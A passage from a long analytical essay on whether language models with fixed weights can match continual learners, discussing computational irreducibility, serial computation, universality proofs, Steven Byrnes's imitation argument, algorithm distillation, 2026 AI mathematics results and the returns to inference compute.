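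Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye turned Wolfram's idea into a formal definition, which Zwirn's paper refines. They treat the process as a function f, where f(n) is its state after n steps. The function is irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) has to follow approximately the same path as some machine that writes out f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). The match is approximate because a machine may pass through values close to the intermediate states without writing the states themselves.

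This is stricter than requiring that no faster method exist. A program can compute 3¹⁰⁰ in 8 multiplications instead of 99 by squaring intermediate results, so powers of 3 don't meet even the weaker requirement. The factorial of 100, the product of the numbers from 1 to 100, seems to need about 100 multiplications, but a program can do them in an order that skips the factorials of smaller numbers. Zwirn uses this example to show that a computation can have no faster method and still not have to pass through every earlier state.

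If a process is irreducible, meaning it has no shortcut, longer reasoning can help only by carrying out about as many steps as the process itself. Some critics therefore doubt that a model with fixed weights could imitate a learner, since learning may also be irreducible.

### Steps that parallel hardware cannot replace

AI developers have gained computing power mostly by running more chips side by side. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that this is not enough for many important problems, where progress requires more computation in sequence. In their Sudoku example, several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on the one filled in before it, so extra people mostly wait.

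Liu and colleagues count a problem as parallel if a network can solve it with a width that grows polynomially with the input's length and a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that length. They call all other problems inherently serial. The cup problem is parallel by this definition because the number of pairing rounds grows logarithmically, even though a network with a fixed number of layers will fail at it once the input is long enough. They propose that predicting cellular automata, simulating many moving bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions are all inherently serial. If they are right, a single pass through a transformer can't solve these problems in general, but a chain of thought can supply the missing steps.

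The argument assumes that some problems in P cannot be efficiently parallelized, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. If so, the hardest problems in P, called P-complete, are inherently serial. They include predicting some cellular automata. Liu and colleagues go further and write that simulating Rule 110, another simple automaton, requires computing each row in sequence.

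Parallel hardware can save some steps by using a lookup table, but the table grows very fast with the number of rows skipped. A cell's value depends on only 21 cells ten rows earlier, so a computer with a table of 2²¹ entries, about two million, could skip ten rows at a time. Each extra row skipped makes the table four times larger, so skipping 20 rows would take about two trillion entries.

Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their claims concern the hardest cases. A parallel method may solve most cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximation. Their claim about mathematical questions is the hardest to assess, because people ask questions of every level of difficulty.

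Their discussion of video suggests a link between sequential computation and memory. If a ball rolls behind a wall, a model that has kept track of its position and speed can update them with little computation per frame, but a model that has lost track has to replay every collision since the ball was last visible. Notes can save reasoning in the same way. An assistant that has stored the current order of the cups needs one step for the next swap, while one that kept only the list of swaps has to work through it again.

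### Language models as universal computers

A language model with no limit on the length of its output can in principle run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) showed this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro using a Lag system, a simple machine that works on a string of symbols. At each step, the machine reads the first two symbols, looks up the pair in a table of rules, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

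"Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal" constructs a Lag system, a set of rules for extending a string of symbols, that can simulate a universal Turing machine and therefore run any program. The system has 2,027 rules, and the paper gives one prompt that makes Gemini apply all of them correctly when it always picks the most probable token. The model's context window can stay small because simple software moves it along the string. Only the string must be able to grow without limit.

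Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and repeated the demonstration with Meta's Llama 4. They also repeated it with untrained networks, whose weights were still random. For these, they trained a separate code to translate the symbols into inputs that the random network already handled correctly, and to translate its outputs back. They conclude that language models are capable of universal computation before training, and that training makes them programmable in ordinary language.

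If even an untrained network can be universal, then universality is weak evidence that a model can do useful work. A laptop is universal too, but it can't edit a newsletter until somebody writes the program. Lewandowski and colleagues infer that when a language model fails at a computable task, it is in principle because nobody has found the right prompt, though they accept that complexity limits what people can get from a model in practice. For continual learning, the proofs imply that for any learning algorithm, some prompt would make a model carry it out by writing out the steps token by token. They don't show how to find that prompt or that running it would be affordable.

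The computation required can be enormous. The string in a Lag system works like a queue, so reaching one symbol can require cycling through all those in front of it, with a model call for each. Brösamle and Eckstein cite a proof by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that a transformer with fixed weights and standard softmax attention can simulate any Turing machine, but with an exponential slowdown. If the number of tokens doubled with each simulated step, a 50-step program would need about a thousand trillion tokens.

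Universality doesn't guarantee reliability on ordinary tasks either. Schuurmans and colleagues could check every pair of symbols they had a rule for, so no untested case could arise later, but nobody can list every case that may come up when a model reasons about mortgages. If each step is right 99.99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 10,000 steps has a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. A model may catch some of its mistakes, but the proofs don't show that it will.

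### What reasoning cannot find out

All of these results concern questions whose answers follow from the input. Suppose instead that the building society's member database has an undocumented column, m_flg, containing only 0s and 1s, and that the employee who created it has left. A 1 means either that the member has opted out of letters or that their account is in arrears. The assistant has to know which before it can prepare a mailing.

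Information theory sets a limit on how much reasoning can help here. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Let X be the meaning of the column, Y everything in the model's weights and context, and Z its chain of thought and answer. The model produces Z from Y, perhaps with some random choices that have nothing to do with the database. The data-processing inequality then gives

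I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

so the reasoning can't contain more information about the column than the weights and context already did.

Suppose the two meanings are equally likely at first, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The column's name, its neighbours and the model's knowledge of other databases point to the right meaning 80 per cent of the time. These clues reduce the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so they provide 0.28 bits of information. A model that answers at once may overlook a clue and be right less often. Longer reasoning can raise its accuracy to 80 per cent but no further, however many tokens it uses. If the model becomes more than 80 per cent confident, it is overconfident.

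A tool call can escape the limit by bringing in new data. The assistant could check whether the society has sent letters to any of the members marked 1 in the past year. If it has sent them to thousands, the column almost certainly doesn't record opt-outs. The result of this check depends on what the column means, so it adds to Y. A calculator's output would provide no information about the column.

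The model still needs reasoning to come up with a query that will distinguish the two meanings. The exploratory queries in Continual Learning Bench's database sequence serve the same purpose.

### AlphaZero

Computation alone can produce great skill when the rules of a task are completely known. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that David Silver and colleagues described in *Science* in 2018, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It started with only the rules and a neural network with random weights. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions. This search usually found better moves than the network's own suggestions, so training adjusted the weights to predict those moves, along with the eventual winner.

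The improved network made the next exploration better, and the cycle repeated over 44 million games of chess. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after about four hours on thousands of specialised chips. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish.

AlphaZero's improvement through self-play doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. A computer with unlimited time could work it out from the rules alone. AlphaZero had the information it needed but lacked a practical way to find good moves. The rules of chess contain nothing about one editor's taste or the meaning of m_flg, so no amount of self-play would reveal either. Mathematics and programming are closer to chess, because a proof checker or a set of tests can evaluate an attempt without human input.

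AlphaZero is also a poor precedent for replacing weight updates, because it stored its skill in its weights. Without those updates, it would have started its last training game with the same random network as its first, however long it had explored in between. At 80 moves a game, a record of its training games would contain more than three billion moves, far too many to fit in a million-token context window.

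Exploring moves during play still helped after training. For AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program that played only Go, DeepMind reported a playing-strength (Elo) rating of 5,185 with exploration and 3,055 for the network alone. Even the lower rating was far above what a random network could achieve. The network's skill came from a very large number of small adjustments to its weights, and nobody has shown that written notes could hold the same skill.

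## Whether a model with fixed weights can imitate a learner

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model with fixed weights can't replace a learner like AlphaZero, however much the model reads or writes.

His example is Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A deep Q network is a program that can learn the game from scratch. Its neural network estimates how many points each possible move will eventually bring. Suppose the network estimates 5 points for a move, but the move scores 1 immediately and the network estimates 6 more from the new position. A better estimate for the move is then about 7, so the program adjusts the network's weights to raise the original estimate slightly. The estimate of 6 also came from the network's weights, so each update depends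 on the ones before it.

Now suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the deep Q network's moves as it progresses from random play to skilled play, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. Byrnes's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The deep Q network improves because its program keeps changing its weights.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change. To go on learning as the original would, it has to reproduce in its activations what millions of updates would do to the original's weights.
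3. The only practical way to know the result of millions of updates to a large learning system is to run them.
4. A transformer with fixed weights can't run them in one forward pass, or in 10,000 passes with a chain of thought.
5. So the transformer may copy play like the play it saw in training, but it won't keep improving over the next ten million moves until it finds strategies that the original never showed it.

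If somebody does run the updates, Byrnes adds, they are using the original learning algorithm and no longer imitating it.

He accepts that an ideal imitator could succeed. With unlimited computing power, it could compare every program that might have produced the moves, identify the deep Q network, and carry on its training. Training a real transformer can only find whichever transformer imitates the moves most closely. He also accepts that a forward pass can imitate a few weight updates, as von Oswald and colleagues showed for regression, but not that it can imitate millions of them, each building on the last.

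### Three claims of different strength

Byrnes also makes two broader claims, which would take different evidence to refute. The first is about meta-learning (training a system to become better at learning), and the second is about new concepts that a model has only in its context.

| Claim | What it rules out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation can't teach continual learning | Copying a learner's actions, then improving as the learner would | A frozen copy that keeps finding better strategies than any in its training data |
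| No form of meta-learning can teach it | The same result from reinforcement learning or any other training method | A frozen model that keeps building new skills on earlier ones over a very long run |
| Models can't work fluently with many interrelated new concepts held only in context | Learning an unknown science from a textbook in the window | A frozen model that solves hard new problems in a field absent from its training |

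The claim about meta-learning follows from the third step of Byrnes's argument, which doesn't depend on how the frozen model was trained. Byrnes adds that searching for a learning algorithm takes a lot of computation because each candidate has to be run to be tested. He estimates that the options in even an ambitious search can be specified with about 100 bits, far less information than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.

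Byrnes illustrates the claims by imagining a data centre sealed for the equivalent of 100 years with a "country of geniuses" inside, Dario Amodei's phrase for a large population of very capable AI systems. Byrnes would expect to find new sciences and schools of philosophy when it was opened, and he doesn't think language models with long context windows could produce them. He grants that future models might match what the geniuses did in their first minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

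In a smaller version of the same test, the model's context window contains a giant textbook on a science wildly different from anything in its training data. Byrnes predicts that the model would be unable to understand, criticise or extend the field. If he is right, longer context windows alone can't produce a century of progress, because each generation of ideas would be as foreign to the model as the science in the textbook.

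Byrnes does not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He leaves open how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. He also doubts that developers could turn the later stages of training into real continual learning, but he doesn't defend that view in the essay.

### Writing out the updates, or running them

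Suppose a model imitated a learner literally, by writing out every new value of the learner's weights. If the learner had a million weights and updated all of them a million times, the model would have to write 10¹² numbers. At one token per number, this would fill a million-token context window a million times and take about 32 years at 1,000 tokens a second. The model could discard old values, since each update needs only the current weights, but a single set of weights would already fill the window.

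Ordinary training code does this work with far less computation. If each update takes ten arithmetic operations per weight, the whole run takes 10¹³ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that arithmetic in a tenth of a second, although loading data and starting each update would take much longer.

A language model that can use a computer could write this code and run it. Byrnes replies to such proposals that the continual learning then comes from the code that collects data and updates weights, not from imitation. He expects that somebody will eventually invent real continual learning and that it will take this form.

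His claim is therefore narrower than it may sound. The building society's assistant could train a small network to predict which members will close their accounts, save it as a tool, and retrain it every month. The assistant's own weights would never change, but the whole system would improve with experience, which is continual learning in the broad sense. But the assistant would get only the small network's predictions. If that network had learned a subtle pattern in members' behaviour, the assistant couldn't use the pattern to write a better newsletter unless it could also extract the pattern from the network and describe it.

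### Reaching the same skill by another route

The calculation covers only a copy that follows the original step by step, and a system could become just as good at Breakout without doing that. A few lines of code that keep the paddle under the ball would play well, even though no known formula gives the million weights that a particular training run ends with. Two deep Q networks that start from different random weights can also play about equally well after training, even if their final weights are very different.

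Even if a training run is irreducible in Wolfram's sense, the skill it produces may not be. Predicting the exact weights may require running every update, but a user wants the skill, which may have a much shorter description.

A frozen model may not be able to find a short description even when one exists. People can write the paddle program because they already understand Breakout. In a science that nobody has invented, finding the short description may take a long series of steps, each depending on the last. The argument depends on how many steps the fastest practical route to a discovery needs, and nobody knows that number for any interesting science.

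The number of updates in the original run is also a poor guide to how long a model with fixed weights would need to learn the same thing. A deep Q network needs many updates because it starts with no knowledge of the task and changes its weights only slightly each time. In the doubling example, a Bayesian predictor that started with the candidate rules needed only two examples. A pretrained model might shorten much longer stretches of learning in the same way, if its training has prepared it for the kind of rule involved.

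One commenter on Byrnes's essay asked whether a network with a very large internal state could do the compressing. The state would serve as the original learner's weights, and each step of the network would serve as an update. Byrnes agreed that such a network could exist in principle. But he had a "rather strong belief", based on engineering judgment rather than a theorem, that training would never find it in practice and that it would run many orders of magnitude less efficiently than the original algorithm.

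Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same argument might have seemed to rule out eight hours of expert programming, which includes learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a model can do this without learning. It was trained on at least two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a century to read day and night, and he thinks somebody with that background could do the eight-hour tasks by recombining what they already knew.

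That may be true, but it makes his position harder to test. Almost any success can be explained afterwards as recombination, since even a new science borrows from old ones. A fair test needs material that researchers have deliberately kept out of the training data.

### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes has proposed such a test. Researchers would train a model on data without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. They would then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask difficult questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail. Nobody has run the experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch.

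He gives two reasons for his prediction. First, the concepts are explained in terms of one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who hasn't understood matrices. Second, a model has to make sense of the page within a single forward pass, because the next pass starts with the same weights. The model therefore looks at each page "with fresh eyes" every time, unlike a student, whose brain changes over weeks of studying the book.

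A commenter objected that the model could write down what it has understood. It could explain matrices to itself in terms it finds easy, and its early layers could use the explanation on later passes. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations and to notice when one isn't working. Byrnes replied that these notes would only make the textbook longer, and that if no textbook can convey eigenvectors in one pass to a reader who has never seen a matrix, a longer one can't either.

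His reply is too strong. In the problem of the 1,000 swapped cups, a model also processes the list from scratch on every pass, yet it can solve the problem by writing down the current order as it goes, which a single pass may be unable to work out from the list. Notes help whenever the fixed network can use them in one pass, even if it could not have produced them in one pass.

Some of linear algebra is like this. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1) gives (2 + 1, 1 + 2), or (3, 3). This is three times the original vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model whose training data never included the term could check this using written instructions and ordinary arithmetic.

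But Byrnes demands much more than following a recipe. A mathematician recognises when a problem about vibrating bridges or web pages is really about eigenvectors, which requires using many connected ideas at once. We don't yet know whether notes can make all those connections available to a fixed network when it needs them. The low scores on invented mathematics in CL-bench are consistent with his view, but they don't show whether the models lacked the concepts or applied them carelessly.

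Byrnes also points to the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data, and to reports that models fall back on familiar ideas when a researcher is doing something very new. Both fit his theory, though companies would want more data under almost any theory. The commenter who defended written notes also thought current models were bad at this sort of learning. He added that AI research might not require it, because the field already has well-developed concepts and can still find plenty of improvements with them.

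### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to train a transformer to imitate a learner. They first trained reinforcement learning agents, each on one small task, and saved everything each agent did, from its clumsy first attempts to its skilled last ones. They then trained the transformer on thousands of these histories to predict the next action from the actions and rewards before it. Because the agents kept improving, predicting their actions accurately required predicting their improvement too.

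They froze the transformer and gave it new tasks with an empty context. One was Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent receives its position as input and gets a reward only when it stands on the goal. After 20 moves it returns to the centre and tries again. As the transformer's own attempts filled its context, it learned to reach the goal. It also improved in the other environments, including a three-dimensional maze that it observed only as images.

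Several controls suggest that the transformer learned something about how to improve from the training histories. Another transformer, trained only on expert play, failed to learn in most environments. When Laskin and colleagues gave both transformers records of a partly trained agent playing Dark Room, the one trained on expert play stayed at roughly that agent's level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal. The transformer trained on histories also needed a context of two to four episodes to learn well, so that it could compare one attempt with the next.

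The transformer also generalised to some extent. In a version of Dark Room with an invisible key and an invisible door, it trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible tasks and came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly new to it. In another test, it chose among ten slot machines. The odd-numbered machines usually paid better during training, while the even-numbered ones usually paid better in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied.

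The transformer also needed less practice than the agents that produced its training data, although those agents ended up slightly better. Byrnes thinks such comparisons prove little. He imagines watching a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat a video game boss, mostly because the friend has to find its weak point. A spectator who then wins on the second attempt has learned how to beat that boss, but not necessarily how to learn.

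The small amount of information in each task supports his doubts. Identifying one goal among 81 squares takes 6.3 bits, and identifying a key and a door takes 12.7. A transformer that learned in training how these rooms work has to discover only that much about a new one. It can search the grid, remember where the reward appeared and go straight back. This is real learning from trial and error, but a deep Q-network that starts from random weights has to learn far more.

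Byrnes proposes a more demanding experiment, where the training histories end well before the original agent reaches its best play. If the frozen model keeps improving as the agent would have, it has learned something about the learning process. Laskin and colleagues train each agent until it stops improving, so their histories already include its best strategies.

The results are easy to misread. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, a defender of the field cited a graph from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* in which the copy scored far above its teacher over about 30 episodes. Byrnes suspected that the copy had trained on much later episodes, when the teacher was better. The defender agreed that this was probably right and that he had misread the graph.

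Zisman and colleagues (2024), however, found some evidence that a copy can surpass its teacher. They made artificial learning histories by adding random actions to a policy's play and gradually removing them. When the policy was mediocre, the transformer they trained on these histories still outperformed the best play in them. But on small tasks like Dark Room, a copy can beat a teacher that often wanders off just by returning to the goal every time, so the result doesn't show that a copy can invent one strategy after another.

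Later systems have extended the method but have not settled the dispute. In 2025, OmniRL was trained on a large number of randomly generated tasks and then adapted in context to standard benchmark tasks it had never seen. According to the same defender, it improved steadily, as a learner would, but did not outperform good agents trained separately for each task. Learning tasks so different from those in training is stronger evidence that a model with fixed weights can imitate a learner than finding a new goal in a familiar room.

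Long histories are another obstacle, because the computation a standard transformer needs for attention grows with the square of the context's length. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) presents a model that repeatedly compresses its older experience into a memory of fixed size. The model generally matched or outperformed the original method with much shorter contexts. This could let a frozen model learn over longer periods.

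A model that imitates a learner may also pick up the learner's assumptions about the world. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that if the tasks in the histories never change, a model may learn to keep relying on whatever once earned a high reward. It would then do badly when conditions changed, such as when the database changes halfway through a sequence in Continual Learning Bench.

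Much of this research still uses small tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) tests its method on Dark Room, PointGoal and CarGoal. Four years of work have shown that a transformer with fixed weights can explore and improve within a family of tasks it was trained for. Byrnes's claim is about open-ended improvement, which none of these tasks is large enough to test.

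### OpenAI's mathematics

Research mathematics is a much larger test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the groups, and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or about 6 per cent of the problems the model attempted.

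The average result took a modest amount of computing, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly to between 1 and 20 million tokens. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. If the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, as is usual in an evaluation, context and reasoning were enough to solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for years.

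That depends on the proofs being right. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The check shows that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians cared about. By 10 October nobody had done so for these results. Techno-Science reported in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October after a reader found a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

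A Lean check doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. In September, OpenAI released a proof that it said solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then found that the Lean code did not match the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

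The most thorough check so far is of a result that OpenAI announced on 26 October, a proof that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics is mathematically consistent. This is half of another famous problem. Five physicists examined whether the Lean code stated the right problem, and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast certain problems can be solved. It asked a group that includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to examine and explain that result, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

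If most of the results hold up, they would show that a frozen model can do more than repeat what it has read. But Byrnes's claim is about new concepts, and hard problems can be solved with existing ones. Earlier in 2026, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks.

The Yang–Mills proof fits that description. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of particles, and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". If a model solved that half soon, that would be much better evidence of new concepts.

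The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to classify. The conjecture is that, for many optimisation problems, even finding a good approximate answer is intractable. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports the first reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof for most of her career. She found much of the text unclear and complained of "lots of name dropping of previous work". That suggests the proof relies heavily on existing ideas. But a new concept can also look like nonsense on first reading, and Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results so far.

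People were also making progress on the conjecture with existing methods. Quanta Magazine reported in *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

The long proofs are some evidence against Byrnes's picture, even if they contain no new frameworks. A 1,147-page proof needs many intermediate results that are not in the training data, and the model has to use them later, when they exist only in its context or files. A frozen model could not do this if it were unable to understand anything new in its context. Byrnes could answer that the intermediate results were new statements about familiar objects, and that understanding such statements is much easier than learning what the objects are.

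When a reader cited an earlier AI system for mathematics, he replied instead that the system relied on Lean to check its proofs, whereas people made mathematical progress long before such software existed. This difference matters more in fields without a proof checker than in mathematics.

The October results also don't test what would happen in the sealed data centre. In nearly every case, the model made a single attempt at one problem, so it wasn't building a theory over many sessions. A closer test would give a fresh copy of the model one of the new proofs, ask it to apply the proof's ideas to a problem in another area, and then have that copy pass on what it learned to the next one. Mathematicians would have to understand the proofs before they could judge whether the ideas were new.

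### If a new method is needed

Even if Byrnes is right, continual learning could still come soon. Scott Alexander makes this point about AI in general in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Some sceptics argue that there is no reason to worry yet, because language models can never match human intelligence and a new paradigm is needed. Alexander replies that the new paradigm might come soon.

Alexander estimates the wait for the next major advance with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, if the last advance of a certain size happened t years ago, the chance that the next one arrives within s years is s/(t + s). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important invention is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 50 per cent within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning,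 which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is about 25 per cent within five years.

The rule uses only dates, and the result depends on which inventions count. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning. He expects the next advance to come sooner than the rule implies, because far more people now work on AI and AI systems are beginning to help them. He also thinks developers could scale up a new method quickly with the computing power they already have.

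But Alexander doubts that the leading companies will risk new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. He thinks they would seriously pursue alternatives only if progress stalled, so the timing of a replacement depends partly on how much further current methods can go.

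## What inference compute buys, and how long it can keep growing

Users can get better results from a language model without changing its weights by using more computation on each answer. They can let the model reason for longer in a single chain of thought, run it many times on the same question and select one of the answers, or set several copies to work as agents, each on a part of the task.

A longer chain of thought adds sequential steps, which some problems need, but the user has to wait while the model writes it. A hundred separate attempts take no longer than one if enough chips are free, but none of them builds on another. Parallel agents can share what they find, but they save time only if the task divides into parts, and one agent has to combine the results. It isn't clear how much this helps. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* let its agent hand work to subagents and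 keep a lasting memory, but an earlier benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences found that an agent with these features was no more accurate than a basic one.

### Recognising a right answer

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. With 500 attempts, that chance rises to over 99 per cent.

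Somebody still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. If a model is right once in a hundred attempts, a random pick is right 1 per cent of the time, however many attempts there are. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, and this model may well make the same mistake five times in a hundred attempts.

Checking answers can help, but the checker's error rate limits how reliable the accepted answers can be. Suppose a program accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If 100 of 10,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 17 per cent of accepted answers are right. Running the model another 10,000 times doesn't improve that figure. A program that accepted only 0.1 per cent of wrong answers would raise it to 91 per cent.

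Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of papers on the economics of AI, therefore expects extra inference compute to help most where people can verify a solution objectively, as in some kinds of mathematics and programming (*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025). The building society's newsletter has no objective check. A hundred drafts may well include one that the editor would print unchanged, but she would have to read them to find it.

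Reliable checks are hard to build even in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier benchmark of open problems whose organisers wrote a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026, the organisers removed two problems because their checking programs weren't good enough at detecting correct solutions. Another project, First Proof, used a pool of thirty expert referees to read 39 submissions, and would have to repeat that work for every new AI system. The proof language Lean avoids both difficulties, but writing a proof in it can be a large job. An OpenAI model's solution to a famous geometry problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

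Repeated attempts also help less than the 63 per cent implies, because problems differ in difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a 2025 model, on 48 very hard mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, but four were the same, so together they solved eight. If every problem had been equally hard and the runs independent, they would have solved about 11.

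### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős shows what spending on inference compute can achieve when answers can be checked almost perfectly. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of the many hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. He picked 68 that nobody had solved by August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of compute and 72 hours of working time, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean.

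Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other four models with reported results, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 an attempt and a 3 per cent success rate.

They then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. The table covers all of GPT-6 Astra's completed attempts at the five solved problems and at 56 of the others.

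| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture.

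The model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at five problems and in none of 172 attempts at 56 others. This result would be practically impossible if the model had the same chance of success on every problem. For most of these problems, the chance of success at this budget seems to be very low, and repeating the attempt a few times does little to help. But three failures on one problem don't show that the model's chance of solving it is very low. If the model had a one-in-three chance, the rate it achieved on problems 548 and 571, it would still fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

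Together, these attempts cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions, compared with about $20,000 and two solutions for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom varied the budgets, the agent's setup and the number of attempts from problem to problem, so these figures don't cleanly measure the returns to spending more.

The $300 limit also needs correcting, because OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices and the software calculated costs using GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. The failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom afterwards counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1.

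Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October. Many of those solutions came in OpenAI's October 2026 release, which used a different model and only a modest amount of compute per result on average. That would suggest that better weights mattered more than additional compute, but the Erdős problems may have taken far more compute than the average result.

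### Equal gains for equal multiples

Charts of inference compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal distance multiplies the spending by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress, but every step costs more than the last. Suppose a model scores 20 per cent when it spends $1 a question and 80 per cent at $100, with a straight line in between:

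score = 20 + 30 × log₁₀(dollars per question)

Raising the score from 20 per cent at $1 to 50 per cent at $10 costs an extra $9, and gaining the next 30 points costs another $90. Each doubling of the budget adds nine points, whether from $1 to $2 or from $50 to $100. With spending on a linear axis, the same data would form a curve that rises steeply and then flattens.

The straight line can't continue, since it would pass 100 per cent before $1,000. It is the middle of an S-shaped curve, which may level off well below a perfect score. Ord's governance report cites a 2023 Epoch AI study in which gains often levelled off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute.

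More recent tests also show limits to longer reasoning. On CL-bench, it added little and sometimes lowered GPT-5.2's scores. Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku models failed on long reasoning chains without summaries.

This can happen when a model spoils right answers as it reconsiders them. Suppose each extra round of reasoning corrects 10 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones. Accuracy p settles where the two effects balance, at 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.05 × p, which gives 67 per cent. More reasoning therefore improves a model that starts at 40 per cent and worsens one that starts at 80 per cent. With a reliable check, the model could stop as soon as it had a right answer, so allowing more rounds would never lower its accuracy.

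### Ord's exchange rate

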